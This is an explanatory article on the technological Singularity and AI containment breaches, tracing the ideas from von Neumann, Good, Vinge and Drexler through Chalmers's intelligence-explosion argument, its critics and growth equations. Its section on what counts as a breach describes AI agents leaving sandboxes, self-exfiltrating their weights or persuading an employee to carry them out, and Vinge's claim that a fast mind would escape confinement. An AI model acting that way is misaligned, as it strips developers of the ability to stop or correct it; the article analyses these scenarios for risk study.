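# The Singularity as a risk scenario, and containment breach in AI development

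## What the Singularity and a containment breach are, and where the ideas came from

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human drives technological progress beyond human prediction or control. Most accounts of how it could happen depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates dramatically. A containment breach is a smaller, more concrete event in which an AI system, without permission, crosses the boundary that separates it from the outside world.

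Nobody has observed a Singularity, but limited containment breaches have happened, several of them in 2026. Even so, the two ideas developed together, because anyone who takes seriously a machine far more intelligent than its makers soon asks whether they could contain it. The 1993 essay that popularized the word "Singularity" already includes an argument about this question.

### Models, agents and sandboxes

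An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. During training, a computer shows the model examples, or scores its attempts at tasks, and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the model does better. For the largest models, this takes months and data centres full of specialised chips. The trained model is stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it.

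A model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers, but an agent can act more directly. Developers make an agent by running a model in a loop with tools, so that it can write and run programs, open web pages or send messages, then check the results and choose the next step. Developers and outside testers run structured tests called evaluations to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations require an agent to run code that could do damage on a real network, so testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and little or no internet access. A sandbox is the usual form of containment, which means restricting an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through permitted channels.

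### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. The earliest known use of the word for the history of technology comes second-hand from the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In a tribute published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958, his friend Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed, in Ulam's paraphrase, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

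Later histories rely heavily on that one sentence, so it matters how it reached print. Ulam (1957) told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter of 30 December that the first draft of the tribute was written hastily to meet a deadline. Still, the remark fits what von Neumann published under his own name. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* described an "accelerating industrial revolution" that had reached the limits of safety, because technology had always had more territory to spread into and was now running out of it. This worry is about the size of the Earth and does not depend on machines that think.

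The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed version of a lecture at an IBM laboratory, is mostly about nerve cells and early neural networks. In the closing paragraphs, Good argued that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over every problem of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this could end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

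Good also suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a "critical size", after which the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

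One difficulty with the loop, raised in a short piece by Good (1962), is that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better design. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, whether the machine alters itself or builds a successor, and whether or not people take part. Good also thought that the world should eventually have only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

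The version that people still quote appeared three years later in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper developed from talks of October 1962 and January 1963, according to its opening note, which is transcribed in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers call such a system a superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so this machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

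Retellings tend to drop Good's condition. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an online entry at History of Information, for instance, replaces Good's comma with a full stop and leaves out the rest of his sentence. The shortened version promises inventions without further human effort. In the full version, that promise depends on whether people can control something more intelligent than themselves, and Good expected the machine to tell them how. He added that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction. The director Stanley Kubrick soon consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer turns on its crew.

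Good still supported building an ultraintelligent machine, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes the neural networks that companies train today. He declined to guess what principles later machines would follow, since machines would design them.

### Vinge's forecast and Kurzweil's curves

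Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism. He first used the term in print in a one-page article in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, according to *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* by the pseudonymous blogger Socrates (2012), which reproduces the page. The text that spread the idea was a talk at a March 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. There, in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, because technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence.

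Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it very probably easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

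All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. From that trend Vinge expected greater than human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The date range in Good's 1959 lecture passed without a useful artificial brain, and the twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had thought more likely than not by then.

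Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast was wrong, which is unusual for a forecast of this kind. He reported on an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, whose participants disagreed about the brain's raw computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that equivalent hardware was ten to forty years away. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, so that computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this last group was right, there would be very powerful computers but no runaway. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required.

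Vernor Vinge expected that if the Singularity was approaching, automation would spread to higher and higher levels of work until it caused true technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the event itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much wider readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Computing power per dollar had grown exponentially through several changes of technology, and Kurzweil took this as one case of a general "law of accelerating returns", by which each generation of technology helps to build the next one faster. He extended the trend to predict that the Singularity would come in 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines and share in the growth, whereas Good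 had expected the machines to leave people behind.

### Accelerating change, unpredictability and explosion

By this point the word covered at least three claims, and each of them could be true while the others were false.

Accelerating change, the subject of von Neumann's remark and the central idea of Kurzweil's book, is the claim that technology advances at a growing rate. The evidence for it consists of trends, and it does not require a superhuman mind. Vinge read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress, and wrote that without superhuman intelligence the result would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Acceleration by itself does not lead to a singular point either. A quantity that doubles every two years still has a finite value on every future date. Certain faster kinds of growth do pass every finite level before a fixed date, which mathematicians call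 a finite-time singularity. This is a property of an equation, so finding one in a model of progress does not establish that the historical event will occur. Vinge blurred the distinction between exponential growth and these faster kinds by writing of "an exponential runaway".

Vinge himself contributed the idea of a limit to prediction. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations ran into the unknowable within decades. Vinge compared the coming change to the one that separates humans from the lower animals, which could not have forecast human affairs because of the gap between their minds and ours. This is a claim about what observers can know, and it could hold even if progress after the wall were slow.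 Vinge did not treat the wall as total, and a good part of the 1993 essay describes what might lie behind it, from human extinction to minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves.

Good claimed that machines able to design machines would set off a rapid series of improvements, which he called an intelligence explosion. Researchers can examine this claim in parts by asking how much of the design work AI systems can do and how much each improvement helps with the next. The claim does not require the outcome to be unknowable. Vinge thought that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits.

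The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A chart of falling computing prices supports accelerating change, but it is weak evidence about whether a machine could design its own successor, and almost none about whether people could foresee what the successor would do. Good's mechanism leads most directly to the question of containment, because it starts with a particular machine in a particular place.

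### Drexler's sealed laboratory

The proposal that Vinge criticised came from *Engines Of Creation*, a 1986 book by the American engineer Drexler. The book made the case for nanotechnology, especially "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler believed that nobody could stop this technology, or advanced AI, because a ban in one country would only let another take the lead. He also believed that even one dangerous replicator must not be released into an unprepared world. Since defences would take longer to design than replicators, he argued, people would need "tactics for containing nanotechnology while we learn how to tame it".

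The simpler tactics included keeping replicators behind multiple walls or in laboratories in space, building in a counter, like those in living cells, that stops a replicator after a fixed number of copies, and making replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. The most elaborate was a sealed assembler laboratory about the size of a thumb, which the user plugs into a computer and directs on a screen. The work takes place in a cavity no wider than a human hair, surrounded by nested layers of sensors, a demolition charge and a thick shell of diamond composite. If anything penetrates a sensor layer from either side, the charge burns up the contents and the shell holds in the pressure. The design lets information out while keeping replicators and dangerous tools inside.

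*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of that field, credits Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators. A follow-up book, which the Foresight Institute hosts online, kept the scheme and added an approval step. Experimental devices that pass a regulator's inspection become approved products and may be released.

Vinge's summary of the proposal, seven years later, differs from the original. In it, Drexler argues that people can confine "transhuman devices", examine their results and use them safely. This fits the thumb-sized laboratory better than Drexler's treatment of AI in the same chapter, where the safety of AI systems depends on redundancy, on mental parts that reject actions on ethical grounds, and on having many systems that check and balance one another as the branches of a government do. Drexler also imagined AI helping to provide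 the defence, with automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than human engineers and use that speed to design "active shields", an artificial immune system against replicators.

Vinge used the same factor of a million for the opposite purpose. He replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find a way out.

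Much of the disagreement about containment depends on what is being contained. Drexler thought that containing simple replicators posed "no great challenge", because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He worried more about people stealing assemblers, because thieves are intelligent opponents. A superintelligent AI would itself be an intelligent opponent, so his confidence about replicators does not extend to containing one. Drexler later worked on the AI problem directly in a technical report published by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. He proposed separating a system's capacity to learn from its knowledge of particular fields, so that developers could limit what a superintelligent problem-solver could do by controlling which specialised knowledge it receives and keeps.

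Writers on AI safety came to call the general idea of confining an AI "boxing", and the confined system an "AI in a box". The box may be a computer without a network connection, or a program that can exchange only text with one human reader. "Containment" has older uses in engineering and biology. At a nuclear power station, it refers to the structure around the reactor that holds radioactive material in when inner barriers fail. In a biological laboratory, it refers to the equipment and procedures that keep microbes from getting out. Turchin (2021) made the nuclear comparison explicit and modelled AI confinement on the safety engineering of power plants, with several levels of defence because any single barrier may fail. Drexler had been sceptical of relying on walls permanently. He called them brittle because replicators "might breach the wall", though the wall in that passage shelters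 people from replicators that are already loose.

### What counts as a breach

An AI system can get past its boundary in two ways. It can act on the outside world, for example by logging in to another organisation's computer, while its weights stay where they are. Its developer can still stop it by switching it off. It can also copy its own weights to computers that its developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. This is harder to do, since the files are very large and need powerful hardware to run, and it is also harder to reverse, because the developer cannot switch off the working copy.

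Neither kind requires the system to defeat a barrier. If an engineer connects a sandbox to the internet by mistake and the agent uses the connection, it has still left its permitted channels. Investigators have to determine separately whether it understood that it was crossing a boundary.

A jailbreak is different from a containment breach. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces output its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. The model breaks a rule about content but doesn't leave its environment, because the output reaches the user through the usual channel. The two can occur together, as when a user persuades an agent to ignore its restrictions and then tells it to break into another network.

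Theft of a model's weights by outside hackers or employees is a security failure that differs from self-exfiltration in who initiates it. An employee who copies the files for money has stolen them, but if an AI system persuades the employee to carry them out on its behalf, the system has breached its containment. The aftermath may look the same in both cases, with the model running somewhere its developer cannot reach.

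That is equally true of an authorised release. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall them afterwards. This is not a breach, because the people in charge of the boundary chose to open it. The model may do as much harm as an escaped one, but the decision to examine is the company's choice to release it, much as it would be the inspector's approval in the scheme for nanomachines.

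Loss of control is a possible outcome in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. A breach that the developer notices and stops within an hour falls well short of that. Loss of control could also happen without a breach, through systems that people deliberately released and came to depend on. The Singularity, too, could happen without a breach. Of Vinge's four routes to it, only the superintelligent computer is something a laboratory could contain. A network that "wakes up" would already extend across the world, and people with better brains or closer links to their computers would already be living outside the laboratory.

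## The argument that machines would design ever better machines

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences, which made it hard for doubters to say which step they rejected. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as numbered premises so that doubters would have to identify the step they rejected. He distinguishes three levels of AI. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI above the human level is more intelligent than any person, and superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

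1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above the human level soon after.
3. If there is AI above the human level, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most believers in the Singularity expect. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

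The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth.

### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers based the first premise mainly on brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine that obeys physical laws, engineers should eventually be able to simulate it, and the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. A second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

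The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have evolved through extraordinary luck on very few planets, and anyone who wonders about the odds must live on one of them. Because of such doubts, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries. He thought the case for emulation was enough to support the premise, because the premise allows a timescale of centuries.

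The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because once a simulation matches a brain, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware could still help find a better method.

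Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's large models are built with machine learning, and developers have repeatedly made stronger ones by using bigger networks, more data and longer training. This is good evidence for the second premise, although it doesn't show how far the method can be extended.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked why the human level should be a threshold at all. The human level matters in this argument only because people are the first designers. Machines can begin designing ever better machines once a system can design AI better than its own designers can, and Chalmers noted that a system far below human intelligence overall might manage this. A critic could also claim that human minds are already near the maximum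 possible intelligence, but it would be surprising if evolution had reached that maximum so recently.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's own claim. The human designers are generation 0, and the first system that surpasses them is generation 1. The ratio of generation 1's intelligence to generation 0's is δ, which would be 1.1 for a gain of 10%. The argument requires every generation to create a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself.

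Chalmers based this on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can design a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, that system is also 10% better at design, so it can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times the human level. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, it takes 49 generations to reach. For the argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system over those 49 generations.

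The same article describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10% might make possible a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. Intelligence then approaches this multiple of its starting level:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

The percentages add up to 20%, but the total improvement is slightly larger because each gain builds on the earlier ones. Three generations bring the total to 1.184 times the starting level, and no number of further generations can take it past 1.214, or about 21% above where it began. Every machine in this series designs a better machine, as Good said it could, but an explosion doesn't follow from that alone.

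Gains can also shrink so slowly that intelligence has no limit. If the first gain is 10% and the gain in generation n is 10% divided by n, intelligence eventually passes every level. But a hundredfold rise would take about 60 billion billion generations, so the lack of a limit would make no practical difference.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument already rules out such a series, because each gain must be at least δ. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real machines would meet the requirement.

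At one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience recast Good's argument with teachers in place of machines. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of a teacher's work, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the process anyway. AI design may well be different, because a designer can change the machine's "brain" and a teacher cannot change the pupil's, but that difference depends on facts about machines that the form of Good's argument does not establish.

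### An explosion without "intelligence"

The premises so far assume that intelligence is a single quantity, comparable between people and machines. Many psychologists believe that people have something like this, a general factor called *g* that explains why those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Some critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact, and others doubt that the pattern would extend to machines.

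Chalmers rebuilt the argument to avoid the assumption. His version needs one self-amplifying ability, G, which could be programming ability. G′(x) is the highest level of G that system x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if from then on G′ rises at least in proportion to G. A system with δ times as much G as its maker can then build a successor with δ times as much again, so the earlier reasoning works without the word "intelligence".

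By itself this yields only better and better programmers. The argument also depends on a second ability, H, that people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science. H must pass any given level once G is high enough, though it may lag far behind G. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, and each generation raises G by 10%, then H will have risen a hundredfold after 73 generations.

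*the singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls the dispute over general intelligence a "red herring" for this reason. This is only partly right, because the new version of the argument can do without *g* but still needs programming ability to rise together with other abilities, and *g* describes this kind of link in people. If programming improved enormously and scientific judgement did not, the result would be a lot of excellent software and perhaps little else.

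Chalmers called the strength of these links an open question and proposed a weaker requirement. A better programmer need not be happier, for example, so long as it is better at building happy systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related doubt, that any measure devised by humans would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so explosive growth in it would still matter enormously.

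### Chollet's objection that intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejected the whole argument in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky co-founded the reply's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence.

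Chollet held that intelligence is "situational". A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and a clever person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". He thought the ability to design AI resides mostly in civilisation, with its books, computers and millions of cooperating people. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to a single mind, from "techne", which also covers the problems people can solve with tools.

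If most of the ability to design AI lies outside the designer, the proportionality thesis may not hold, because a designer who is 10% more intelligent may improve the whole process by much less than 10%.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed this argument on his blog, saying that the theorem is trivial and concerns random problems. Yudkowsky explained the mistake with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two in three. The rule works for a coin with any bias, whereas a rule that always answers 73% works for only one. A person is more general still, and can notice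 patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as heads, tails, tails, repeated over and over. No method beats chance if every sequence is equally likely, but the real world has patterns, so some methods are more general than others there. This answers Chollet's argument from the theorem, but not his point about surroundings.

Chalmers had already replied to commentators who thought a machine would lack a body or a culture. He said that builders can give an AI system a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate both, though he admitted that simulating an environment as well as a brain might take more resources.

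Yudkowsky argued that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything human players had learned. The example favours his argument, because a computer can play Go very quickly and determine exactly who won each game. Designing AI requires experiments that use a lot of computing time, and their results are often harder to judge.

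Chollet's evidence from human lives is weaker. He argued that if intelligence brought such power, people with exceptional IQs would take over the world, and they don't. But human brains are all nearly the same in size and design. Nobody could have worked out the limits of human achievement from the cleverest chimpanzee, as Yudkowsky observed, and the cleverest human is no better guide to the limits of machines. Still, this gives no reason to think that the ability to design AI rises in proportion to intelligence.

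The two came closer to agreeing about the history of science. Chollet said that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give researchers better tools, yet has progressed roughly linearly. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades but blamed human bureaucracies, and expected a single unified machine to avoid the problem. He presented this as an impression and offered no evidence for it in the reply.

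Yudkowsky's best argument answers the claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in the design of AI. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. The number is made up, but it illustrates how progress could speed up far less than thinking and the world would still see fifty years of AI research in one.

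### Thorstad's objection that the growth lacks support

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), of Vanderbilt University, set aside the dispute about definitions and accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come near the human level. Thorstad disputed the assumption that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Thorstad argued that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gave four further reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run out, and performance has risen more slowly than the computing power behind it.

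Also according to the article, the only evidence for the proportionality thesis was a single example. Chalmers had argued that Alan Turing was only slightly better at designing things than an average person, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad objected that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries remained, so it can't show what happens many generations later. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and his machines may have had no ability to design anything. It is also unclear whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small, since the computer is evidence that it was large.

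The criticism succeeds against the example. Chalmers had claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and in his 2012 response he said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had examined it, because the whole argument might depend on it. Thorstad examined it twelve years later, and the thesis still had little direct support.

Defenders have since tried to show that the argument can rest on weaker assumptions. Chalmers had already suggested that speed and numbers might achieve much of what greater intelligence would. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human, even if none of its individual thoughts were better than theirs. This version of the argument requires fast hardware and many copies of a capable system, but not that each generation be more intelligent than the last.

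A 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author makes a similar argument. Its abstract, posted online under the title *rebooting the singularity*, separates a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is far easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In the comments, a critic doubted that running twice as many AI researchers would double the research. The co-author asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer, and argued that her copies would start with the same ideas but could learn new ones, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less talented people. The critic replied that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Both effects are plausible, and the thought experiment cannot show which is larger.

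This loop partly answers Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. Harder problems slow research if the number and skill of researchers stay the same, but here the researchers are machines that become more numerous and more capable. Progress accelerates if their output grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, a condition that can be written exactly as a growth equation.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to philosophical criticism, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. This weaker claim is compatible with most of Thorstad's case, which targets growth over many orders of magnitude. But anyone who predicts a catastrophe has more to explain if growth is slower because, as Thorstad pointed out, rivals then have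 time to catch up and people have time to react.

### What definitions settle and what needs measurement

Parts of the argument hold by definition or by arithmetic. If people build human-level AI by an extendible method, AI above the human level will follow, because that is what "extendible" means. Repeated gains of at least 10% will eventually pass any given level.

The condition "absent defeaters" also depends on definition, and the definition is broad. Chalmers acknowledged that one can class a shortage of resources either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. If a shortage counts as a defeater, the conclusion would remain true even if a lack of computer chips stopped every intelligence explosion before it started.

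The choice of scale is partly conceptual too. Chalmers conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Thorstad, for example, cited chess programs whose Elo ratings, the standard scores for playing strength, rose steadily while computing power grew exponentially. But every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in the rating means the odds grew exponentially. It is just as easy to choose a scale that overstates growth. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad reasonably doubted that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. A test of proportionality needs a scale on which a doubling has a definite meaning, such as the time a system needs to complete a given research project.

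Once a scale is fixed, the proportionality thesis can be tested empirically. Researchers could give successive AI systems the same design task and measure how much better each system's successors are. They would have to repeat this over several generations, because a single comparison would have the same fault as the Turing example. They could more easily test the link between G and H, by checking whether models that improve at programming also improve at other work. They can confirm the first premise only by building human-level AI.

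Even perfect measurements of ability would not show whether anyone will use it. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivational. People might decide not to build such systems, or a machine might choose not to create a successor because doing so was against its own interests. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point told Chalmers that their government would probably not try to prevent AI above the human level, since doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

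## The mathematics of runaway growth

Whether a feedback loop explodes or fades depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one. Most attempts to work this out start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A measures the capability or efficiency of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant that scales that rate. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the rate depends on the current value of A. If A doubles, the rate stays the same when p is 0, doubles when p is 1 and quadruples when p is 2.

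When p is 1, A grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest, and each doubling takes the same time. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. A keeps growing forever, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows the effect on a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

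| p | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | A after 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

With p at 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. All the doublings together take 10 years, so A passes every finite level within that time, and the equation has a finite-time singularity. The same happens for any p above 1, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the previous one, so the total is finite. If p is only 1.1, that fraction is about 93% and the singularity comes at year 100. Moravec (2003) had been surprised that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he worked through exponents just above 1 and found that every exponent above 1 produces one, though the date moves later without limit as p approaches 1.

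Recent papers derive p from the economics of research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual derivation, which starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. But suppose that AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling their efficiency then doubles the number of them that can run at once, so L rises in proportion to A, and the exponent becomes

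p = 1 + λ − β

This is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r, the returns to research effort λ/β, is above 1. Researchers have to estimate r from data. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, points out that A in this model measures efficiency. The supply of research labour explodes, while each worker stays as intelligent as before. He treats the model as a lower bound, since the same workers could also try to make AI more intelligent.

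### Growth with and without a final date

A power of A is a convenient choice, but real progress need not follow one. Let the rate be any function f(A) that stays positive. Rising by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the driver's speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

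t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A passes every level before t*. If it is infinite, A may grow forever, but there is no date by which it has passed every level. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite exactly when p > 1.

This might suggest that all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but the following equation is a counterexample:

dA/dt = A log A

Because log A has no upper limit, the growth rate A log A eventually exceeds kA for any constant k, so A overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but also has no upper limit. A therefore never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the solution, log A grows exponentially, so A is a double exponential, or an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and a 21-digit number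 after three. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity.

Kurzweil thought technology was growing double-exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), derives this in two ways. In its basic model, knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, and adding it to the model makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. The second derivation adds a network effect. If each of n users gets a benefit proportional to log n, the network's total value is proportional to n log n, and a term of that form in the growth equation also produces a double exponential. Kurzweil believed the historical record supported him, because computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth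 century, every two years mid-century and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, did not expect a mathematical singularity. He considered exponents above 1 but rejected them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. However, his first derivation makes the questionable assumption that spending on computers follows a fixed schedule. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, saw no reason for this, since growing knowledge ought to make the economy richer. If growing knowledge increased spending in this way, the equation would behave like one with an exponent above 1 and would again produce a singularity.

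### The population singularity of November 2026

The impossibility of infinite knowledge is also a weaker objection than Kurzweil thought, because an equation can be accurate for a long time and still eventually predict an infinite value that never occurs. For example, in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When the day came, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

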